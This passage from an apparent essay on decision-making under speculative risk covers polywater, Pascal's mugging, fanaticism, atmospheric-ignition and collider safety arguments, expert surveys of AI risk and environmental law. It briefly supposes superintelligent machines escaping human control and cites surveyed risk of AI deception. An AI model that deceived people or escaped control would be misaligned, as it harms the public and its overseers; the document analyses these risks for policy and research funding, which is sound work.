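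The scientific step is sometimes enough. In 1969 Nature printed a letter warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might "grow at the expense of normal water" anywhere in the environment, until it had replaced all the water on Earth and killed everything. Hansson thinks people were right to dismiss this. The supposed properties were highly implausible chemically, and scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist. It was also only one of countless imaginable chemical disasters. A newly synthesised chemical might conceivably set off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer, but a ban on synthesising chemicals would end the development of new drugs.

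However, chemists had to study polywater to find out that it did not exist. If they had heeded the warning and stopped trying to make it, people might still be worrying about it.

People may disregard a possibility even if scientists have not ruled it out. Hansson's example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which Andrew Wakefield made in a 1998 article based on falsified data. Studies have since found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. The vaccine might cause autism through an unknown mechanism, but so might skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream. The vaccine might even protect against autism. Parents can ignore the bare possibility of harm because it neither singles out the vaccine nor favours harm over protection.

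For the fourth step, Hansson uses three marks of seriousness. A possibility deserves more attention if it involves something new, if its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and if it would disturb a complex system that is now in balance, such as an ecosystem. Raising civil servants' pensions might conceivably lead to a nuclear war, but governments have raised pensions many times. Releasing a new species of earthworm to aerate the soil deserves more attention, because the worms could spread for centuries and nobody could collect them. It would be reasonable to hesitate over the worms even after biologists had dealt with every specific worry.

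### Looking back from the future

In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) developed the last step as a way to make moral decisions under uncertainty. For each option, the decision-maker imagines the future in which that choice would be hardest to defend, then judges the choice using only the information available today. This differs from avoiding regret, because a person who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms and still have been right to refuse.

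In one of Hansson's examples, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building, and no fire ever breaks out. The owner can defend the purchase because a fire was possible and the alarm could have saved lives. If a fire had broken out, he might have wished he had also bought a much more expensive sprinkler system. He could still have defended his decision not to buy one if fires were improbable and he needed the money for other things.

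If one option is acceptable from every future, the decision-maker should choose it. Otherwise, Hansson proposes a rule that can be written as a formula. Let *f*(*a*, *v*) be how badly option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from future *v*. Then:

Choose the option *a* for which the largest value of *f*(*a*, *v*), over all futures *v*, is smallest.

The rule resembles preparing for the worst case, but it can account for probabilities, because what people knew about them affects how blameworthy a choice is. The owner who skipped the sprinklers is easier to defend if fires were rare.

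The values of *f* are moral judgments, and people will disagree about them. Hansson goes through the exercise anyway because hindsight makes the possibilities concrete. He points out that after an accident, a company seldom defends itself by saying that the deaths were an acceptable part of maximising expected value. If nobody would be willing to give that defence, it is useful to know this before making the decision.

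### Betz's three classes

Hansson's tests compare possibilities with one another. Betz instead sorts them by how well people have checked them against existing knowledge:

| Class | What people have shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | It is consistent with what we know | A physical system as intelligent as a person |
| Merely articulated | Neither that it is consistent nor that it is inconsistent | Mirror bacteria kill a substantial fraction of all species |
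| Falsified | It is inconsistent with what we know | Polywater replaces the oceans |

The word "verified" is slightly misleading, because Betz uses it to mean only that a possibility fits our background knowledge, not that it will happen. Even this is harder to establish than it sounds. If a climate model leaves out something scientists know, the future it produces may be inconsistent with their knowledge.

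Betz developed the scheme while working on climate forecasts, to escape a dilemma. If scientists count only verified possibilities, they may overlook the worst case because nobody has checked it yet. Norton's evidence-based definition of possibility carries this risk when people use it to decide what to prepare for. But if scientists count everything that nobody has refuted, they have to include many wild ideas. Betz therefore keeps several kinds of possibility separate. Betz had once struggled to decide which kind should guide policy, but came to think the question ill-posed because verified, falsified and merely articulated possibilities all matter to decisions.

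The classification doesn't settle how much weight to give each class, which is what a minister would most like to know. It is more useful to a research funder, because research can move a possibility out of the middle class, as it did with polywater. Researchers therefore have most to learn about the possibilities in that class, which have merely been articulated. In 2014, the claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control was one of them. Nobody had shown that it was consistent with everything known about computers and institutions, and the impossibility arguments that might have refuted it do not work.

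### "So do not build it"

One argument for banning advanced AI is that it could cause a catastrophe. Under the test of alternative effects, the reply is that advanced AI could also prevent one, for example by designing a vaccine in time to stop a deadly pandemic. The catastrophe prevented must be as serious as the one feared. If the fear is human extinction, a vaccine that saves a million lives is not enough, but the pandemic might be one that would otherwise have killed everyone. As long as both sides rely on what could happen, nobody can say which outcome is more plausible, so the argument for a ban fails. That doesn't mean anyone should build advanced AI, because the two possibilities together support neither conclusion.

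Nuclear war and pandemics are possible without advanced AI, so "a catastrophe" is too vague to pass the test of alternative causes. People losing control of machines more capable than themselves is specific enough, since it cannot happen unless somebody builds the machines. But whether the argument passes also depends on who is deciding. If one company stops building such machines and its competitors carry on, this catastrophe may be almost as plausible as before. The argument therefore supports a ban that covers everyone more strongly than it supports one company stopping.

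Of the three replies available to supporters of a ban, the best is to describe how the catastrophe would come about and give evidence that it is more likely than the rescue. But the argument then no longer rests on mere possibility, and others can assess the evidence.

Supporters of a ban can also argue that advanced AI would be new, that its owners could copy it anywhere, and that it would disrupt economies and governments. These are good reasons for care, but they don't justify a ban. Electricity also had all three features, and banning it would have been a terrible mistake.

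The remaining reply concerns who bears the danger. Hansson holds that everyone has a moral right not to have others expose them to risk, though strong reasons can override it. A benefit to one person does not automatically cancel a danger to another. People accept the risk from other people's cars partly because they may drive too, or benefit in other ways from a society with cars. Someone who builds advanced AI exposes billions of people to risk without asking them, so a possible rescue may not fully make up for a possible disaster. This is a serious objection to building AI, but it also applies to banning it if the ban leaves other people exposed to a pandemic that AI would have stopped.

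Bans are also hard to undo. In the early 1980s many countries barred men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Hansson reports that many countries still had a lifelong bar in 2020, although it made donors scarcer and, with better blood tests, gave no extra protection.

### "So study it"

The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so people should study it, supports a different action, which is studying AI. The full argument is that studying advanced AI can help people avoid a catastrophe, that avoiding one is urgent, and that people should therefore study it. The possibility that AI will prevent catastrophes concerns an effect of AI, not an opposite effect of studying it, so it is another possibility for the study to examine.

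It can even make the study more valuable. Suppose that building advanced AI is equally likely to add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe or to take two away, and that nothing else matters. A study could find out which. Compared with not building, the average change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, is:

Build without a study: ½ × (+2) + ½ × (−2) = 0

Study, then build only if it is safer: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2) = −1

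Without the study, people have no reason to prefer building AI to banning it. Using the study to decide cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point on average, or by half a point if its answer is right only three times in four. If AI could only add to the danger, the study would be useless for this decision, because people should refuse to build AI whatever the result.

The example, with its two outcomes and exact probabilities, is far too simple. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) warns against oversimplifying the range of possibilities in this way. Nobody has such figures for advanced AI, but the reasoning does not depend on them. When people do not know whether an action would do more harm or good, it is harder to justify forbidding it and easier to justify finding out.

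Asking how well we could defend each choice later (hypothetical retrospection) gives a similar answer. Ignoring advanced AI would be hardest to defend after a disaster that a small group could have foreseen. A ban would be hardest to defend if AI later proved safe and people had died of diseases it could have cured. A small study would be hardest to defend if advanced AI never came, but the loss would then be only a few researchers' work for some years.

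### What still limits the argument for study

A study can also have the opposite of its intended effect. It might give builders ideas, which is why Szilard wanted his patent kept secret. It might also wrongly reassure people, or frighten them. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, scientists voluntarily put off some of the work. The following February, participants at a conference agreed that the dangers were manageable, and research resumed with safeguards. Hansson complains that 44 years later some activists, and a good part of the ethical literature, still treated the technology as largely unknown and potentially disastrous. Researchers can reduce the dangers of a study by keeping some details private and publicising reassuring results as well as alarming ones, but the dangers are still a reason to plan it carefully before starting.

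The test of alternative causes matters more here. People might avoid the catastrophe just as well without the study, because engineers would learn to control the machines while building them. A study done now might also be about the wrong kind of machine. The hope of cheap desalination was no reason to fund nanotechnology in particular, because nobody could outline how nanotechnology would provide it. Likewise, researchers who want money to study advanced AI should be able to outline how their work would help, for instance by naming a decision that the result could change.

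The argument for study also applies to every other imaginable catastrophe. In 1969, someone could have argued that chemists should study polywater because it might destroy the oceans, and that study was worth doing. But someone could make the same argument about every other chemical that might conceivably end the world. If a study costs $200,000, as in the earlier example, a million studies cost $200 billion. Finding an opposite possible effect rules out few of these studies, because it can defeat the argument for a ban but usually not the argument for a study. To choose advanced AI over the other candidates, a funder needs something that most of them lack, such as a plausible mechanism or at least a rough estimate of the probability.

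## Dealing with very small probabilities

A rough probability helps a funder to choose between possible catastrophes only if the stakes have a limit. The $200,000 study in the earlier example would show people how to avoid a tenth of the damage, so it pays for itself when the damage is more than $2 million divided by the probability:

| Probability of the damage | Damage at which the study pays for itself |
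|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in a million | $2 trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | $2 quintillion, more than 10,000 years of the world's output |

All the property in the world is worth less than $2 quintillion, but people who write about catastrophes also count lives. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the study would be worth doing at any probability above one in 40 billion. If the loss also includes people who would otherwise have lived in the future, and there are a million times as many of them, the threshold falls to about one in 40 quadrillion, which even a study of polywater would meet. If the stakes can grow without limit, every probability above zero is high enough, and the funder can no longer use expected value to decide which studies not to fund.

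### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009) turned this problem into a short dialogue called *Pascal's mugging*, the name that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the problem. A mugger stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in an alley, realises that he has forgotten his gun, and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, which is 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is far less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

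The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal allows one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

Expected gain: 10¹⁸ days ÷ 10¹⁶ − 1 day = 99 days

Pascal believes in maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

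While the mugger was offering money, Pascal had a good defence, because his confidence fell as the promises grew. If he had always thought the chance of receiving *n* days was less than one in *n*, no promise would have been worth a day of his life. He lost when he gave up this defence and accepted a single probability for promises of every size. But to avoid doing that, he would have to assign zero probability to the mugger's powers being unlimited, and it is hard to see how a fallible person could be so certain.

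The mugger's argument also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. A researcher applying for a grant could make the same appeal.

### Ignoring the smallest chances

The obvious remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it.

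Nobody has found a principled way to choose the threshold. The naturalist Buffon, a contemporary of Bernoulli's, proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. Monton suggested about one in two quadrillion, which is just high enough to justify refusing Bostrom's mugger. Governments that followed Buffon's threshold would ignore large asteroids, since the chance of a large impact in a given year is about one in a billion, according to an estimate cited in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). Yet governments sensibly pay astronomers to look for them.

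A threshold can also give different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a dam has a one in 500,000 chance of failing this week. That is above the threshold, so the engineer should take it seriously. But the chance that the dam fails on any particular day is only one in 3.5 million, so if she lists the seven days separately, she would ignore every one of them under the rule. Petra Kosonen has examined versions of the rule that avoid this problem. In one of them, tail discounting, the decision-maker ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. Dividing the dam's failure into seven outcomes makes no difference, because they stay next to each other in the ranking, but the amount of probability ignored is still arbitrary.

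Small risks from many people cause a similar problem. If 100 million drivers each take a shortcut that has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone, about ten people will die, even though each driver's risk was well below the threshold.

### Letting tiny chances count

The alternative is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something vast can outweigh a good that is certain. Wilkinson (2020) defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Harris, in *Summary*, illustrates it with a donor who has £1,500 to give to one of two charities. One distributes mosquito nets and would very probably save a life with the money. The other hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives could continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* describes the hoped-for computers as made of positronium,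 an atom that normally destroys itself in less than a millionth of a second.

A fanatical donor gives the money to the simulations if the possible gain is large enough. This reasoning is even more permissive than the argument from physics, because it requires only that the donor not be certain that the laws of nature forbid the project, rather than know that they allow it.

Wilkinson defends this conclusion by arguing that the alternatives are worse. One cost of rejecting fanaticism is having to turn down very attractive trades, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, have a story that shows how. A dying woman, say, has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a series of better tickets, each good for ten times as many years as the last and only 0.1% less likely to work:

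| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 of them she holds a ticket that is almost certainly worthless, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends going all the way to the last ticket. A timid theory lets her stop somewhere and refuse an increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

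Timidity has odd consequences, though it is the natural choice for a cautious funder. The usual explanation is that value has an upper limit, so near that limit even a vast number of extra happy lives adds almost nothing. How close the world is to the limit depends on how many happy lives there have already been, so a funder choosing between a safe project and a long shot might need to know how many there were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also makes this objection. Beckstead and Thomas add that timid theories tend to require implausibly extreme caution, yet still recommend some strange long shots.

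Wilkinson lists two more problems with rejecting fanaticism. People who reject it must either judge pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine which gamble is better. They must also often reject a ranking of gambles that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

Recklessness has drawbacks too. It conflicts with plausible principles about when one option is better than another, and it ranks any chance of an infinite gain, however small, above every finite certainty. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) concludes that a general rejection of fanaticism is untenable because it is inconsistent with three modest principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. But Tarsney adds that turning this into a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism requires much more contentious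 assumptions.

None of this settles what a funder should do, and I doubt that a funder needs to wait for philosophers to settle it.

The devil states exact odds, but Pascal made up his one in 10 quadrillion. People can often investigate the probability of a real danger before anyone has to decide how to treat it, as physicists have done for two ways the world might end.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

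At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not get hot enough, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 without those measurements.

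The following year Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report. They compared how quickly hot air would lose energy as radiation with how quickly it would gain energy from fusion:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Like exploratory engineers, the physicists chose pessimistic numbers wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that every fusion releases 17.7 MeV, which is close to the maximum possible. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at around 100 billion degrees, whereas bombs heat the air to a few million. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across, and Trinity released roughly a hundred-millionth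 of the energy needed to do that. The report's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

A safety factor of 1.6 would not be reassuring by itself. In March 1954 the same laboratory's Castle Bravo bomb exploded with the force of 15 megatons of TNT, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8 megatons because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. An error of that size could cancel a safety factor of 1.6, but it could not make up a shortfall by a factor of a hundred million.

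The 1946 report recommended further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe (1946) told the public that the concern was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, recalled that nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

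In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. That limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Compton's account is doubtful, because the 1946 argument compares rates of energy and doesn't produce a probability. The physics was a much better reason to go ahead than any such number.

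### Colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up near New York in 2000, some people feared that it would create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. Under certain assumptions, a strangelet could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Some people later feared that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole. That fear led to a lawsuit, and Hansson quotes writers who cite the lawsuit in support of preparing for highly unlikely events.

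Physicists' main reply was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. Since the Moon has survived, they argued, such collisions must be safe.

This is a strong argument, but it has two gaps. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and may pass straight through. When two beams meet head-on in a collider, they can leave something almost at rest, with time to react with the matter around it. A 1999 analysis for RHIC addressed this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up in new stars and destroy those stars. Based on the number of exploding stars astronomers see, the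 analysis put the danger at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the other gap in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Only people whose planet has survived can consider the question, so the survival of the Earth and its neighbourhood is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

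In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that tiny black holes would not destroy the Earth, each needed only if the previous ones fail. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

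Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If those figures were right, even someone who never ignores a small probability would need extraordinary stakes to worry about the collider.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take a number like 10⁻⁴⁰ at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may be wrong. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

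P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument A is sound, and it is the only part that a safety report calculates. P(not A) is the probability that the argument is unsound for any reason.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one in 1,000 that the catastrophe will happen if it does:

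If the argument is sound: 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 ≈ 1 in a billion

If the argument is flawed: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The effect is much greater with Mangano's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are each only one in a million, the total is 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as high.

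One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw can be in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had a sound theory but left a reaction out of their model. Before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age.

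Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider. The end of the world would kill 6.5 billion people, so if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

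They were right to ask for more checking, but 0.15% is less bold than they suggest. A mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument for RHIC, the estimated danger fell. If a safety argument fails, how much we should worry depends on whether we have another reason to expect disaster, and for the colliders nobody had a good one.

The formula seems to help Pascal's mugger, since it gives Pascal a reason to doubt his own estimate of one in 10 quadrillion. Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that they have given people a reason never to drop a pencil. They answer that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two chances cancel. Pascal can say the same, because a being with unlimited powers might equally reward him for keeping his wallet. This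 is Hansson's test of alternative effects, which works only when nobody can describe a mechanism that makes one outcome more likely than the other. The physicists had to do the calculation because Teller had described such a mechanism.

For advanced AI, the formula matters most to people who think they can prove it impossible. Suppose that a sceptic is 99% sure that such a proof is sound, and thinks that if it is not, there is a 10% chance that someone will build advanced AI this century:

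0 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

A sceptic would have to be far more confident than that to consider advanced AI as improbable as the mugger's magic. That much confidence would be unreasonable, given the flaws in the proofs discussed earlier.

### Expert estimates for AI

That calculation concerns only whether anyone will build advanced AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent large set of estimates of the danger from AI. Its survey questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses,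 or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

In one scenario, governments and organisations take no further measures aimed at AI. The average answer was then at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. In another scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average for dangerous capabilities then fell to 12%, and no risk had an average below 5%.

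These percentages are easy to misread. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage, so a catastrophe in this sense may be far short of the end of the world. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, which means that fewer than 272 people produced each average. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Answers to other questions show how much the definition matters:

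| Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 12% to 21.5%, depending on the scenario |
| Catastrophe from AI, with a threshold of 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |

The last two rows come from forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite for comparison. The 3% is the median forecast from AI experts in one of the tournaments. Forecasters in the same tournament who had excellent records on other subjects gave a median of about 0.4%.

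The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because there have been millions of crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to provide a rate. There is also no theory from which to calculate the probability, whereas there was one for asteroid 2024 YR4. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether their judgment about such an event is any good.

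A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose a kind of disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a forecaster always says 1%. In a year without a disaster, the forecaster's penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001 points, which is far too small to notice. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers a hundredfold for a whole career and still rank among the best.

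Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers cannot support a precise policy. They recommend measures that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. But imprecise numbers are a problem, in some form, for every large decision about a new danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation to that of the Challenger engineers, who warned against the space shuttle's launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to support them. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgments.

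The objection is also much weaker against a study than against a ban. In the earlier example, the ban was justified only if the probability was above one in ten, so it matters a great deal whether experts have exaggerated. The study was worth doing at one in 5,000, and both 3% and 0.4% are well above that. Even if the lower figure is ten times too high, the study is still worth doing.

### Whether AI belongs in this debate

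*Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses Pascal's mugging as irrelevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". But the mugger could have claimed a high probability too. A claim deserves weight only if the people making it know the subject and can explain how the disaster would happen. Many people who predict disaster from AI meet this standard. Machines already do original research in mathematics, and companies are spending heavily to make them more capable, so the arrival of advanced AI is not improbable. Whether it would cause a catastrophe is much less certain, but nobody has an argument that justifies a probability as low as one in a trillion.

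Tiny probabilities also arise when a funder asks what one study will achieve. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and 1,000 studies costing $200 million in total would reduce it to 0.9%. Together, the studies have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which most people would think worth the money. Each study's share of that chance is one in a million. A funder who judged the studies one at a time and ignored every chance below one in 100,000 would turn down all of them.

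A single study may have only a small chance of making the difference because many others share the work, just as one vote rarely decides a large election. The chance that Pascal's mugger will deliver the vast reward he promises is small because nobody has any reason to believe him. A funder can tell these cases apart by asking whether the whole research programme would be worth its cost. For AI, that depends on whether the research could remove a tenth of the danger, which can't be determined from expert estimates of how large the danger is.

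## How laws and public bodies exclude speculative risks

Philosophers have not agreed on how small a probability people may ignore, but public bodies must make decisions anyway. An agency that approves an oil terminal must decide which accidents to analyse, and somebody may sue if it leaves one out. Regulators and judges have therefore had to state how a danger that deserves attention differs from one that is merely imagined.

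### The worst case in American environmental law

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. The agency publishes the results in an environmental impact statement. It may then approve the project even if the statement predicts serious harm, so the rules about what belongs in a statement only determine which effects the agency has to study.

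A federal court held in 1973 that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but that it could not avoid writing an environmental impact statement just because it required some forecasting. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees the process, issued a binding rule for cases in which an agency lacked essential information. The agency had to obtain the information unless the cost was exorbitant. If the cost was too high, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still went ahead, it had to publish an analysis of the worst case, with "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence".

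Without such a rule, an agency could have left out a danger because nobody had studied it. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, however remote the chance.

The duty to describe a worst case was a problem because anyone can imagine a worse one. CEQ (1985) complained that the duty had led judges to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the courts' own principle that an environmental impact statement need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

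CEQ's first remedy was draft guidance in 1983, which suggested that a harm should have to meet an initial threshold of probability before the duty applied. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms, and CEQ withdrew the draft in 1984.

The final rule used evidence as the test instead. CEQ (1986) abolished the worst-case analysis, which it thought could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to evaluate unlikely catastrophes, provided that "credible scientific evidence" supported the analysis and that it did not rest on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the rule of reason. When several people asked for a definition of credible evidence, CEQ quoted a dictionary, which defined "credible" as "capable of being believed", and told agencies to use methods that scientists generally accept and to report responsible minority views. Others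 wanted agencies to state how probable each harm was. CEQ declined to require this, but encouraged agencies to give a figure when they had a fairly reliable one.

An agency had to discuss a catastrophe if scientists could explain how it might happen, even when nobody could say how likely it was.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the new rule in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State, and a state agency had warned that the development could reduce the valley's mule deer herd by more than half. An appeals court ordered the Forest Service to analyse the worst case if it could not determine the effect on the deer. CEQ had already abolished that duty, but the appeals court thought that the Act itself required it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and accepted CEQ's reason for the change, which was that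 worst-case analysis gave too much weight to highly speculative harms.

### Attacks on nuclear sites

The 1986 rule did not settle how to treat dangers that someone would have to cause deliberately. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to discuss terrorism in its environmental reviews. It argued that an attack was too far removed from the effects of licensing a plant, that nobody could calculate the risk, that the law no longer required a worst-case analysis, and that security secrets did not belong in a public document.

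In 2006 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected all four arguments, in a case about storing spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The judges pointed out that the NRC was working hard to protect nuclear sites from terrorists, so it could not reasonably call an attack too speculative to consider. They also held that an agency can discuss a risk in words even when it cannot calculate the probability.

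Three years later the appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours ruled the other way, in a case about renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek reactor. The judges reasoned mainly that the NRC does not control aircraft or terrorists, so the licence would not cause the harm from an attack in the sense the Act requires. This argument would apply equally if an attack were likely, so it is about who is responsible for a danger, not whether the danger is speculative. The western court had the stronger argument about speculation, because people were already acting on the threat. The NRC also complied with that court's ruling fairly easily. It added an analysis of an attack to its Diablo Canyon review in 2007, concluded that the environmental effects would not be significant, and let the project continue.

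The 1986 wording on unlikely catastrophes remained in force until 2025, when CEQ withdrew all of its regulations under the Act on President Trump's instructions. Since 2023 the Act itself has required agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not specify whether those include unlikely catastrophes. Each agency now decides this in its own procedures, subject to court review.

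### Pfizer and the purely hypothetical risk

European judges had to decide how much evidence would justify a ban. For years, farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, leaving doctors unable to rely on related drugs.

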